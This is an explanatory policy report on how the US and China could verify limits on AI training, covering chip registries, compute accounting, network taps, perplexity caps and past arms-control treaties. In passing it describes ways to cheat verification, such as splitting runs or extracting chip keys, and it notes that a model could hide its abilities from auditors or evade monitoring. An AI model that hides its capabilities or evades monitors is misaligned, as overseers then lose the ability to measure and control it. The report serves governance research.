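Chips that have not yet been made would be the easiest to track, because so few companies can make them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features. A registry could record each chip as it left the factory and track it to a data centre. A rival could then see how many chips each company had bought and where they were, but not what the company did with them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think that a registry would be enough to control new chips, because governments could halt production at a handful of factories if it failed. They also think that a factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build in secret today.

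Chips already in use are much harder to find. Epoch AI, a research organisation, counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch knows the location of far fewer chips. Using permits, company documents and satellite pictures, it has found the data centres that house 15 per cent of the total, though it looked only for very large sites, and a government with spies and sales records would do better. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner, which is far more than the 29,000 needed for the forbidden run.

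Satellites can reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 MW, enough for 10,000 H100s, by their cooling equipment. Smaller data centres look more like other commercial buildings, and there are many more buildings to check. Infrared images and electricity records can narrow the search, but they can't distinguish an AI training run from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published estimate of how often such methods raise false alarms. BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, according to Ansari, which is an average of only 150 kilowatts.

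For these reasons, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) advises governments to track chips rather than rely on spotting buildings. Inspectors could start immediately with existing technology. They would visit the data centres each country declared, count the chips, and install cameras to show whether any were removed. The drawback is that foreigners would be walking around the sites.

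Servers in known places could instead check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is near. This would reveal only a rough position, and nobody would have to enter the building. But the chip signs its replies with a secret key, and a government that extracted the key could use it in a decoy at the declared address and move the chip elsewhere. Today's chips are probably not secure enough to prevent that.

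Chips made in China would be harder to count. The registry works because nearly every advanced chip passes through the same few companies, most of them in countries friendly to the United States. Chips that Chinese factories make for Huawei do not pass through TSMC, so American officials could not count them from TSMC's records. A chip factory is too big to hide, but satellite images don't show how many chips it makes, so an accurate count would require inspectors inside Chinese plants. Ansari warns that manufacturing will not stay concentrated enough for this kind of control for much longer, while the research needed to use it will take years.

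If every new chip goes into the registry, governments have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. After that, a secret stock could not grow and would slowly wear out, but it could still be used for a forbidden run if it were already big enough. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of the system to fail as the amount of computation needed for a dangerous model falls.

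### Finding out what the chips are running

An inspector who has found the chips still has to work out what they are being used for, because the same chip can train a model one day and run a finished one for customers (called inference) the next. The least intrusive method is to measure how much power the site uses and how much data moves around it. Ansari reports that software that looks for patterns in such measurements has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. The operators in those tests were not trying to fool the software, and nobody has systematically tested it against a company that disguises its training. Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would work against a determined state.

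Inspectors could also use compute accounting, in which a data centre logs what its chips did and the inspectors confirm enough of the log to show that the remaining chip time is too little for a violation. Suppose a site with 50,000 H100s must account for 5 million chip-days over 100 days, and inspectors confirm that 3 million went to inference for customers. The other 2 million are too few for the forbidden run, which needs 2.9 million. But two sites with the same gap would have 4 million unexplained chip-days between them, enough for the run if they could work on it together.

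*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a large training run might be split among groups of perhaps 5,000 chips, and that a cheating government would have every reason to do this. If splitting a run loses little efficiency, as the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* assumes, inspectors must add up the unexplained chip use across the whole country. In a country with ten million chips, they would then have to explain about 99.7 per cent of everything the chips did.

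To check the log, inspectors could pick entries at random, run the same work again on other chips, and see whether the results match. If 5 per cent of the entries were false, a sample of 60 would contain at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time. If only 0.3 per cent were false, which is all that the forbidden run would require, inspectors would need to sample about 1,000 entries for the same confidence, which is still a modest number. But two runs of the same program can give slightly different results, so a mismatch does not always mean cheating. Re-running the work also requires the developer's code, data and model, which no company would send to a rival's computers.

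The Oxford report proposes a neutral data centre that both countries build, inspect and guard together. While a developer's chips are working, a device at the developer's site turns the code, the data and the model into short strings of characters called cryptographic commitments. A commitment reveals nothing about the files, but it will not match them if anyone changes them. Later the developer sends the files to the neutral data centre, whose computers check them against the commitments and then run the tests the two governments have agreed on. The other government can also submit secret tests of its own, but the data centre releases only the verdict.

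This would prevent most of the leaks of secrets that make states refuse inspections, but it would do so by putting both countries' most valuable AI secrets in one building, which would become a prime target for espionage. The Oxford report lists the design of such a building among the problems that still need research.

The commitments have to come from hardware that both governments trust. Some leading chips already offer confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while the chip works on it and produces a signed statement of which program ran. The weakness is that Chinese officials would have to trust a chip that Nvidia designed, and American officials one from Huawei. Neither side could confirm by inspection that a chip is trustworthy, because examining the whole structure of a finished advanced chip destroys it.

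The alternative is to put a recording device, called a network tap, on the cables between the chips and leave the chips themselves unchanged. A tap can use older and simpler electronics, which the two countries could inspect or even manufacture together. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper from a major machine-learning conference, gives a design, still schematic, for a gateway device that captures all the traffic in and out of a cluster of chips for later checking.

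Scher and Thiergart's preferred method requires no access to code. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, keeping connections fast within each group but making those leading out of it very slow. Chips answering customers' questions only have to send out text, while chips training a large model together must keep exchanging corrections to the model, which can come to terabytes at every step for a trillion-parameter model. The slow connections would therefore leave enough capacity for serving customers but severely slow training across groups. However, developers keep getting better at training over slow connections, and some newer kinds of training spend much of their computation generating answers, which looks much like serving customers.

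None of this works at a site that a government has not declared, and there the best sources are people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker of the RAND Corporation and four colleagues, describes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle establish compliance without the others:

- security features built into AI chips, such as confidential computing
- network taps
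- sensors that measure power use and similar signals, which inspectors compare with the declared work
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

The human layers can reveal both hidden data centres and false logs, and they need little preparation, but Baker and colleagues are unsure how well they would work. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people lie. A small secret project would be easier to hide than a large one because it needs fewer loyal people, and severe punishment for leaks would also help a government keep a project secret.

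### How long the tools would take to build

Published estimates of when verification could be ready differ widely. According to the Oxford report, states could not verify rules about data-centre computations if they signed an agreement today, but could if they first made a serious effort for five years. The report estimates that off-chip devices such as network taps might take as little as several months to design, build and install, while new on-chip mechanisms would take several years to become a meaningful share of the world's chips. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for readiness and found that the ones most useful for a treaty were the least mature. One of these is a meter inside the chip that counts operations. Its circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. H100s already contain similar counters, but they were designed for debugging and are accessible to software. A tamper-resistant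 version would need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to spread, or five and a half to eight years in total.

Scher and Thiergart agree that the vast majority of the methods they survey are years from use, but they think countries could probably manage verification of many agreements "even if it is needed very soon", because physical access can often stand in for immature technology. For example, inspectors can look at the cables instead of relying on chips that report their own connections, and a camera on the loading bay can replace chips that prove their location. In Koopmanschap and Barten's more extreme version, inspectors who can't tell what a group of chips is doing can insist that the operator turn it off, and can easily confirm that it has no power.

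The two conclusions are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. The Oxford report deliberately assumes that militaries and intelligence agencies will use the same data centres, and it looks for methods that protect their secrets. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments will be alarmed enough about AI to let inspectors in. With the tools of 2026, the United States and China could therefore check a compute cap at declared sites if each let the other's inspectors live there, but not if they insisted on keeping their secrets. The obstacle is partly technical and partly the risk of exposing secrets to inspectors.

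The Oxford report's estimate of several months for off-chip devices looks optimistic given what engineers had built by the second half of 2026. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, has an interest in the field's success, but its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* claims no more than pilots and early components. Amodo's pilot uses network taps and re-runs work on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted instruments to racks of H100 servers so that a government-funded team of attackers can try to defeat them. The attackers control the test plan and publish the failures too, which is the right way to find out whether such devices would survive a hostile state. A rack holds dozens of chips, while a large training run uses tens of thousands. The estimate also assumed a focused effort, which nobody had made. In August 2026 IFP, an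 American think tank, recommended that Washington use its new AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

### A draft treaty that relies on inspectors

Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues drafted a treaty based on physical access in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025). All four work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and runs below 10²² FLOP would be unrestricted.

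These thresholds are very low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and the draft would forbid training a new model on that scale. People could keep using existing models. The draft sets the thresholds low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and setting them too high could cause irreversible harm.

Intelligence agencies and police in the member countries would first locate existing chips, using sales records, mandatory reports from owners, power data, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. New chips would go straight from the factory to monitored sites, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Outside those sites, nobody could keep more than 16 H100s or their equivalent together. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need around five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at the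 speed assumed earlier, so a group that stayed within the limit would pose little threat on its own.

Satellites could not detect a group that broke the limit with a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which takes about 290 H100s for 100 days and draws about 0.3 MW. If even 300,000 of the world's untraced chips stayed hidden, they would be enough for about a thousand such runs at once. The draft argues that the danger comes from the absolute number of chips outside monitoring, so it would remain even if the registry soon made the old chips a small fraction of the total. It also expects each government to assume that the other is hiding some. The draft's rules would make declared sites very hard to misuse, but finding undeclared chips would depend on traditional intelligence work, and a lower cap would increase that dependence.

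Scher and colleagues believed their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once. They acknowledged that the political will did not exist, that verification might leak secrets, and that the United States would give up its lead. An appendix describes a slower approach that starts with confidence-building and transparency measures and adds limits later, as earlier arms control did.

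### What a cap on training compute would miss

Even if the two governments had perfect knowledge of every training run, they would not know how capable the models were. In recent years, better algorithms have cut the computation needed to reach a given capability by a factor of about three each year. If that continues, a model that needs 29,000 H100s for 100 days in 2026 would need about 9,700 in 2027, just under the size that satellites can reliably find. It would need about 360 by 2030 and only 13 by 2033. To keep capability where it was, the governments would have to lower the cap on computation by a factor of three every year, and within a few years they would have to detect clusters small enough to fit in a cupboard.

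The average also includes sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation required by a factor of about seven when it appeared. The threefold figure also comes from a period before AI did much of the research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it was helping to build its successors.

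The draft treaty therefore bans research that leads towards superintelligence or would undermine the checks. Enforcement would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. The treaty's drafters think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. Inspectors would also look at medium-sized training runs for methods not on an approved list, since a new method would be evidence of forbidden research. This might well expose a large programme, but it would be much less likely to expose a small team with a good idea, even though such an idea can be worth two years of ordinary progress.

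A limit on research would also need a definition of what is forbidden. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define the uses of computing power that improve AI's capabilities, so that a rule could restrict those and leave safety work alone. They exclude anything that takes little computation, which makes the task more manageable. They still find the boundary too unclear to classify work exactly, and recommend treating doubtful cases as forbidden. A company could evade the definition by relabelling its projects, and an inspector could detect this only by reading them.

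METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) gave an idea of what such reading involves. Anthropic invited METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, into the company to judge how far AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but blacked out most of the evidence behind them, because that information could speed up other developers. Much of the evidence was also ambiguous, and researchers at both organizations remained quite uncertain about what it showed overall. Anthropic is unlikely to show a Chinese inspector secrets that it withholds from its American competitors. Amodei wants every frontier company to give outside evaluators the kind of access METR had permanently, and calls this the key step for making any promise to slow down verifiable. It could work between companies that trust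 the same evaluator. For agreements with authoritarian governments, he proposes only to attempt coordination while taking "the challenges of verifying compliance" seriously.

A training cap also doesn't limit the computation a model uses after training. Since 2024 developers have improved their results by letting a model compute for longer before it answers, and a country could keep to the cap while using ten times as much computation on each answer. To limit that, inspectors would have to monitor inference, meaning the ordinary use of AI across the economy. Scher and Thiergart call this difficult because it requires knowing about every running copy of a model. The most promising approach they offer is to keep the model's files inside one well-guarded data centre and monitor it closely.

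### Could governments limit capability itself?

In late November 2026 OpenAI suggested a different yardstick, one that responds to better algorithms as well as to more chips. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a passage and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If the passage has N tokens and the model gave the probability pᵢ to the one that actually came at position i, then

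perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would score lower. The logarithm of perplexity is the "loss" that developers try to reduce in pretraining. This is the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns from a very large body of text. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures and proposed that developers promise not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that on 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, called for limits on how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards in place before each step up.

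A perplexity limit would fix the main weakness of a compute cap. If a new algorithm let a developer reach the same loss with a third of the computation, the developer could reach a lower loss without exceeding the compute cap, but a perplexity limit would stop it at the same point as before. One METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, preferred a perplexity limit to a compute limit for this reason, in a comment that appears in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase.

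Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss, one of which is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. The history of OpenAI's models also supports Kaplan's point, since Don't Worry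 About the Vase observes that GPT-5.2 barely improved on GPT-4's loss in almost three years, while OpenAI's models became vastly more useful.

Kaplan also objects that developers could easily change their training to make the loss look worse while the model stayed just as capable, and that they would put more effort into reinforcement learning if a limit applied only to pretraining. Kaplan considers reinforcement learning more likely than pretraining to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Kaplan would track loss together with a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

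Pachocki had already acknowledged some of these problems, including the neglect of later training and the difficulty of comparing models from companies that divide text into tokens differently. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a shared set of test passages would solve the comparison problem fairly easily. They worry more that companies would game the limit. For example, a very capable model could give every token containing the letter Z a probability of zero. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the model's perplexity would be infinite and it would pass any limit. Auditors would notice this trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the training algorithms and the data, and perhaps train the model a little further to see whether it was hiding abilities. Companies would also keep inventing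 better algorithms without using them, and anyone who left the agreement or stole those algorithms could catch up very fast. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal as a first standard that companies could improve, and would add a limit on algorithmic progress itself. They point out that Pachocki does not say who would judge whether a company had complied.

All of this concerns developers in general, mostly American ones. Auditing would be much harder between the United States and China. Inspectors can learn a lot about compliance with a compute cap from cables, power meters and chip counts, but to check a perplexity limit they have to examine the training code and data, which each country most wants to keep from the other. OpenAI hesitated before publishing even its loss figures, because competitors can learn from them where the company stands. Perplexity is a better measure than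 compute of what the two governments would want to limit, but it is harder to verify, at least until something like the neutral data centre exists.

### Which limits could be checked

The table sorts the main candidate limits by what inspectors could find out about a government that was trying to cheat. "Checkable now" means the methods exist, whether or not either government would accept them.

| Possible limit | Status | What checking it would involve |
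|---|---|---|
| Total size of the largest AI data centres | Checkable now | Satellites, for sites above about 10 MW. The limit would restrict ordinary uses as well. |
| A halt to making advanced AI chips | Checkable now | Inspectors at a small number of large factories, including those in China. |
| A shutdown of declared AI sites | Checkable now | Inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. |
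| A cap on training compute at declared sites, with inspectors living there | Checkable now | Chip counts, cameras, slow cables and logs. Inspectors would learn a great deal besides. |
| The same cap, with code and data kept secret | After more research | Network taps or confidential computing, and a neutral data centre. Perhaps five years of serious effort. |
| A rule that developers may run only models that have passed agreed tests | After more research | The same tools, plus better tests of what models can do. |
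| A limit on computation used for inference | After more research | Monitoring of ordinary AI use, and security that keeps copies of models from leaving known sites. |
| A limit on perplexity | After more research | Shared test passages, and auditors who can read training code and data without leaking them. |
| A cap on training compute at small undeclared sites | No known method | Whistleblowers and spies might find some sites. Nobody could be confident of finding them all. |
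| A ban on research into better algorithms | No known method | Interviews and intelligence work might expose a large programme, but probably not a small team. |
| Detailed rules for AI in weapons | No known method | The Oxford report expects only limited verification even after five years of work. |

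## Do rival states sign agreements whose compliance they cannot check?

Nobody has a reliable way to check a ban on research into better AI algorithms, or detailed rules for AI in weapons. This doesn't by itself rule out agreement on them, because governments often sign agreements they can't check. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which is fewer than one a year and only slightly more than the number of wars between states. They range from the INF Treaty, which let American inspectors live for years outside a Soviet missile factory, to agreements that only ask each government to report on itself. The count uses a broad definition that includes demilitarised zones, measures against accidental war, and the Treaty of Versailles, which the winners imposed on the loser, so many of the agreements are confidence-building measures rather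 than limits.

Tefera, Kumar and colleagues (2026) give a rough idea of how many agreements go unmonitored in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*. At a two-day workshop run by Uppsala University, they sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how much oversight each provides. In the strictest agreements, an independent body confirms what governments report. In others, governments make reports that nobody confirms, or they can raise concerns with each other but have no binding procedure. The largest group, nearly 40 per cent or about 50 agreements, has no oversight at all. Independent verification was most popular in the 1990s, when 17 new agreements included it, but no new agreements in the 2000s did.

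These figures need some caution. The article lists SALT among the achievements of independent inspection, although SALT relied on satellites. An agreement with no oversight clause may also be easy to check from outside, as the interwar naval treaties were. Most importantly, the database contains only agreements that governments signed, so it omits any negotiations that failed for lack of verification. The 40 per cent refutes the claim that states never sign without verification, but it can't show how often the lack of verification stops them.

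### Two routes to an agreement

Vaynman argues that governments accept intrusive inspections in some agreements and settle for self-reporting in others depending on how sure each government is about the other's temptation to cheat. A government that puts the chance of facing a strongly tempted rival at 10 or 90 per cent is fairly sure, while one that puts it at 50 per cent is as uncertain as it can be.

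Governments that expect each other to cooperate often rely on an informal understanding, because it is enough and monitoring has drawbacks. If they become less sure of each other, they hedge by signing a formal agreement with light monitoring. Governments that expect cheating sign nothing, unless they become less sure that the other side would cheat. A deal is then worth the risk, but only with heavy monitoring.

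Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agreement is worth 10 to a government if its rival complies, and that having no agreement or understanding is worth 0. If the rival cheats, the government loses 10 with no monitoring, 4 with light monitoring, and nothing with heavy monitoring, which exposes the cheating in time for a response. Light monitoring itself subtracts 0.8 and heavy monitoring subtracts 2.5, mostly because monitoring reveals secrets.

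| Chance that the rival will cheat | Informal understanding | Light monitoring | Heavy monitoring | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.0 | 7.8 | 6.5 | Informal understanding |
| 30% | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 | Light monitoring |
| 70% | −4.0 | −0.6 | 0.5 | Heavy monitoring |
| 90% | −8.0 | −3.4 | −1.5 | No agreement |

A government that lowers its estimate of the chance that its rival will cheat from 90 to 70 per cent still thinks the rival will probably cheat. It signs anyway because the higher chance of compliance now justifies the cost of the inspectors.

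Vaynman thinks that doubts on both sides probably made the INF Treaty possible. Ronald Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", and in September 1987, three months before the signing, American officials were still arguing over whether its new leaders really meant to cooperate. In Moscow, Gorbachev's advisers had noted that the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republicans' losses in the 1986 midterm elections had weakened Reagan.

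The treaty also needed inspections that both sides could tolerate. The missiles travelled on mobile launchers, which satellites could easily miss. Coe and Vaynman recount that Washington first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then decided it could not accept them on its own territory. It later proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving the gate without revealing the design of a permitted one. The Soviet leadership concluded that its generals had opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The quarrels among Reagan's officials fit Vaynman's account better than Tefera and colleagues' claim that verification requires "mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability".

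One well-documented treaty can't establish a general rule, especially since a historian can find political uncertainty before almost any event. In a 2014 dissertation, also called *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman tested the theory on agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. After controlling for other influences, Vaynman found that leadership changes and public unrest both made agreements more likely. Their effect on the amount of monitoring depended on the two states' earlier relations, as the theory predicts. Even so, leaders change far more often than rivals sign arms control agreements, so the uncertainty that can make a deal possible seldom leads to one.

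The theory predicts that the United States and China will agree to limit AI only with heavy monitoring, if at all, because many people in Washington expect China to cheat. It also predicts that the two will be willing to sign agreements with little or no monitoring on subjects where each expects the other to behave sensibly anyway, such as avoiding an accidental war. The AI dialogue and incident channel of 2026 fit the second prediction.

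The theory also suggests when a limit might become possible. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated the New START nuclear treaty, reads Vaynman's 2026 book as advising governments to look for openings "during times of rapid change and mistrust". Trump's reversal on guardrails in Shenzhen and the *Qiushi* article on losing control of AI may have made each government less sure of what the other wants. But Vaynman's evidence concerns larger upheavals, such as Gorbachev's rise to power, and Xi Jinping still leads China. Even after an upheaval, the theory predicts that both governments would insist on heavy monitoring, which for a compute cap in 2026 means letting each other's inspectors live at the data centres.

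### A ban on biological weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the strongest counterexample to the claim that rivals refuse to sign agreements they cannot check. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects a violation can consult the other members or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members, including the United States and the Soviet Union (now Russia), can veto action.

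The United States had already given up most of what the convention would ban. On 25 November 1969 Richard Nixon announced the end of the American offensive biological weapons programme. His government had a nuclear arsenal to deter attacks and little to gain from perfecting a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy. His order, published by the National Security Archive, allowed defensive research to continue. The Americans destroyed their stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the factories (Leitenberg, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, testimony to Congress, 2014).

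Britain, which had also given up its biological weapons, proposed a treaty. In his announcement, Nixon (1969) supported the British draft but promised to seek "necessary safeguards". The Soviet Union at first opposed a separate ban on biological weapons, then accepted one in 1971 on condition that the verification provisions be removed. A treaty without the Soviet Union would have been nearly worthless, so the United States and Britain agreed. The final text omitted the British draft's on-site verification and its ban on research.

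At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, its leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme. The expanded programme had 40 to 50 facilities, many under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At least seven or eight factories were ready to make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents along with the means to deliver them. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, this was by far the largest biological weapons programme any country has run.

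Leitenberg does not know why Soviet leaders did this, but concluded from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that American disinformation did not affect the decision. After 1969, American intelligence used a double agent to tell Moscow, falsely, that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. The White House and the CIA learnt of this scheme only in 1971 and had it stopped by the middle of that year. Inspections could have shown Moscow that the story was false, but if Leitenberg is right, better monitoring of the United States would not have removed the Soviet motive to cheat. Monitoring of both countries might still have deterred the Soviet Union, which is presumably why Moscow wanted the provisions deleted.

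Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme long before they had proof. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments got proof in October 1989, when the director of a Soviet weapons laboratory defected to Britain. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times to close the programme. Gorbachev knew about it but repeatedly denied it. Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992, and Russia promised to open its military laboratories, but it dragged out the talks until they collapsed in 1996. When Leitenberg testified in 2014, three military sites were still closed to outsiders.

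The violation harmed the United States less than its scale suggests. The planned weapons could have reached Alaska, Europe and China, but not the rest of the continental United States, and American nuclear weapons remained a deterrent. The United States stayed in the convention after it had proof of the violation. In July 1991 it and the same Soviet government signed START, a nuclear treaty with inspections. So a major breach of the unverified treaty didn't end arms control between the two countries, though it gave the Americans good reason to insist on inspections.

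Governments spent a decade trying to add verification to the convention. According to the Federation of American Scientists, its members agreed in 1986 to exchange data to build confidence, and in 1991 they asked a group of experts to study possible verification methods. They began negotiating a protocol in 1995. The 2001 draft would have required countries to declare relevant facilities, accept visits to them, and allow investigations of suspected breaches. That July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected it, arguing that it would fail to expose cheats and would put defence and business secrets at risk.

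This argument is a plain case of the transparency–security trade-off, and the United States did have secrets to protect. Weeks later, *The New York Times* revealed that American scientists had built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and assembled a small production plant from commercial parts to learn how an enemy might do so. Officials called this work defensive, but an inspector might have disagreed, because the convention separates permitted work from banned work largely by its purpose, which no instrument can measure. The United States therefore preferred an unverified treaty to a partly verified one, and the treaty remains in force without inspections.

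### Promising not to aim missiles

In June 1998, at a summit in Beijing, Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin announced that their countries would not target strategic nuclear weapons at each other. This may be among the hardest arms control promises to verify. A missile's target is a set of coordinates in a computer. An inspector could read them, but the crew could load new ones within minutes of the inspector's leaving.

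The pledge required no change from the United States, which had kept its missiles aimed at the open ocean or without a target loaded since making a similar agreement with Moscow in 1994. It did not affect American war plans or the ability to strike China. China had only about twenty missiles that could reach the continental United States and was thought to store their warheads separately, so aiming the missiles would not have been the slowest step in preparing an attack. Shortly before the summit, *The Washington Times* had reported a CIA assessment that China had most of these missiles pointed at American cities, an embarrassment that the pledge addressed without removing any missiles.

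Beijing had wanted a mutual promise not to use nuclear weapons first, which Washington would not give. The two governments settled for a less substantial agreement that left both arsenals as they were, and they reaffirmed it in 2009. There is no evidence that either has broken it, but a violation would be almost impossible to prove. The practical benefit was small, since it meant only that a missile launched by accident might fall in the sea. The agreement was mainly a way for the two governments to tell the public and each other's officials that their countries did not regard each other as enemies.

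### A promise not to steal trade secrets

In Washington in September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of intellectual property through computer networks to give its companies a commercial advantage. American companies had for years accused Chinese hackers of stealing designs, negotiating positions and source code, and keeping the pledge would have required China to change what it was doing. The two leaders also set up a ministerial dialogue and promised to respond to each other's requests for help with investigations, but they created no body to judge compliance.

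Promising not to steal secrets to help its companies required almost no change from Washington, which already said it didn't do this. Both countries could still spy for national security, which covered one of the most damaging Chinese operations of the time, the theft of the US government's personnel records on more than 20 million people. The promise was a larger concession for China, but refusing it also carried risks. In 2014 American prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking companies. In the weeks before Xi's visit, newspapers reported that Obama was preparing sanctions, and Beijing sent a senior security official to Washington to head them off.

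Although the pledge came with no agreed method of verification, the United States had some ways to detect violations. Hacked companies sometimes notice, security firms investigate break-ins, and American intelligence agencies have their own sources inside foreign networks. At the press conference, Obama said the question was whether words would be "followed by actions". Motive was the hardest part to check, because a stolen aircraft design could help either an air force or an airliner manufacturer, and the pledge allowed only the first use.

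The best-known measurement is in *Redline Drawn*, a June 2016 report by the American security company FireEye. FireEye had followed 72 hacking groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. The number of networks they broke into fell from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than 10 a month by May 2016. This is good evidence that something changed, though FireEye could count only the intrusions it saw.

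The pledge is unlikely to explain the whole fall, because the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the summit, and was steepest in the summer of 2015, when American sanctions looked likely. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and attacking corruption in them, which gave officers less room to hack companies for private profit. Military hackers had been careless and easy to identify, and some of the work later moved to China's civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers tried harder to hide. If they did hide better, part of the fall was only in what FireEye could detect. CrowdStrike, another security company, reported in October 2015 that hackers it tied to the Chinese government had been trying to break into American technology and drug companies since the day after the summit.

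These explanations are compatible, and some support a modest role for the pledge. Xi may have been willing to give up crude military hacking because it was becoming an embarrassment, and the promise let him get relief from sanctions in return. China also made a similar promise to Britain in October 2015 and endorsed the rule at the G20 summit that November, which would have been odd if it meant to ignore the rule entirely.

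By 2018 American officials were openly accusing China of breaking the 2015 agreement. In November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China was well outside its bounds. In December prosecutors charged two men with working alongside China's Ministry of State Security to steal data from more than 45 companies and government agencies, partly by breaking into firms that managed other companies' computers. The Justice Department said this violated the agreement, and Beijing called the charges fabricated. Washington was by then fighting a trade war in which Chinese theft was one of its main complaints, so it had a reason to publicise breaches. But the charges are better evidence than a general claim that China cheats, because they named people, methods and victims, and Britain and other allies made the same accusation.

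The hackers in that case had been attacking such firms since about 2014, so some of the theft probably continued throughout the quiet period. The evidence supports at most partial compliance for two or three years, while the threat of sanctions was fresh and China had its own reasons to change.

### When governments sign without checking

Coe and Vaynman's model helps explain why the lack of monitoring did not stop these agreements. In the worked example from their inequality, monitoring must catch at least 43 per cent of secret attempts if successful cheating is worth 6 to the cheat. If it is worth only 2.5, the inequality holds even when monitoring catches nothing, because the gains from keeping the deal are enough. The model leaves out an even easier case, in which the state would not build the weapon even without a deal. Coe and Vaynman call this case "uninteresting" because such a state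 needs no deal to stop it. But governments often sign promises to do what they would have done anyway.

Raustiala (2010), in *Information and International Agreements*, argues that governments often deliberately negotiate "shallow" treaties that write down the status quo, because they are wary of promises that they or others may later want to break. States rarely violate such treaties, but they also rarely change their behaviour because of them. Even the big nuclear treaties of the Cold War, most of which the United States and the Soviet Union could check, rarely forced either country to alter its planned forces much, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025).

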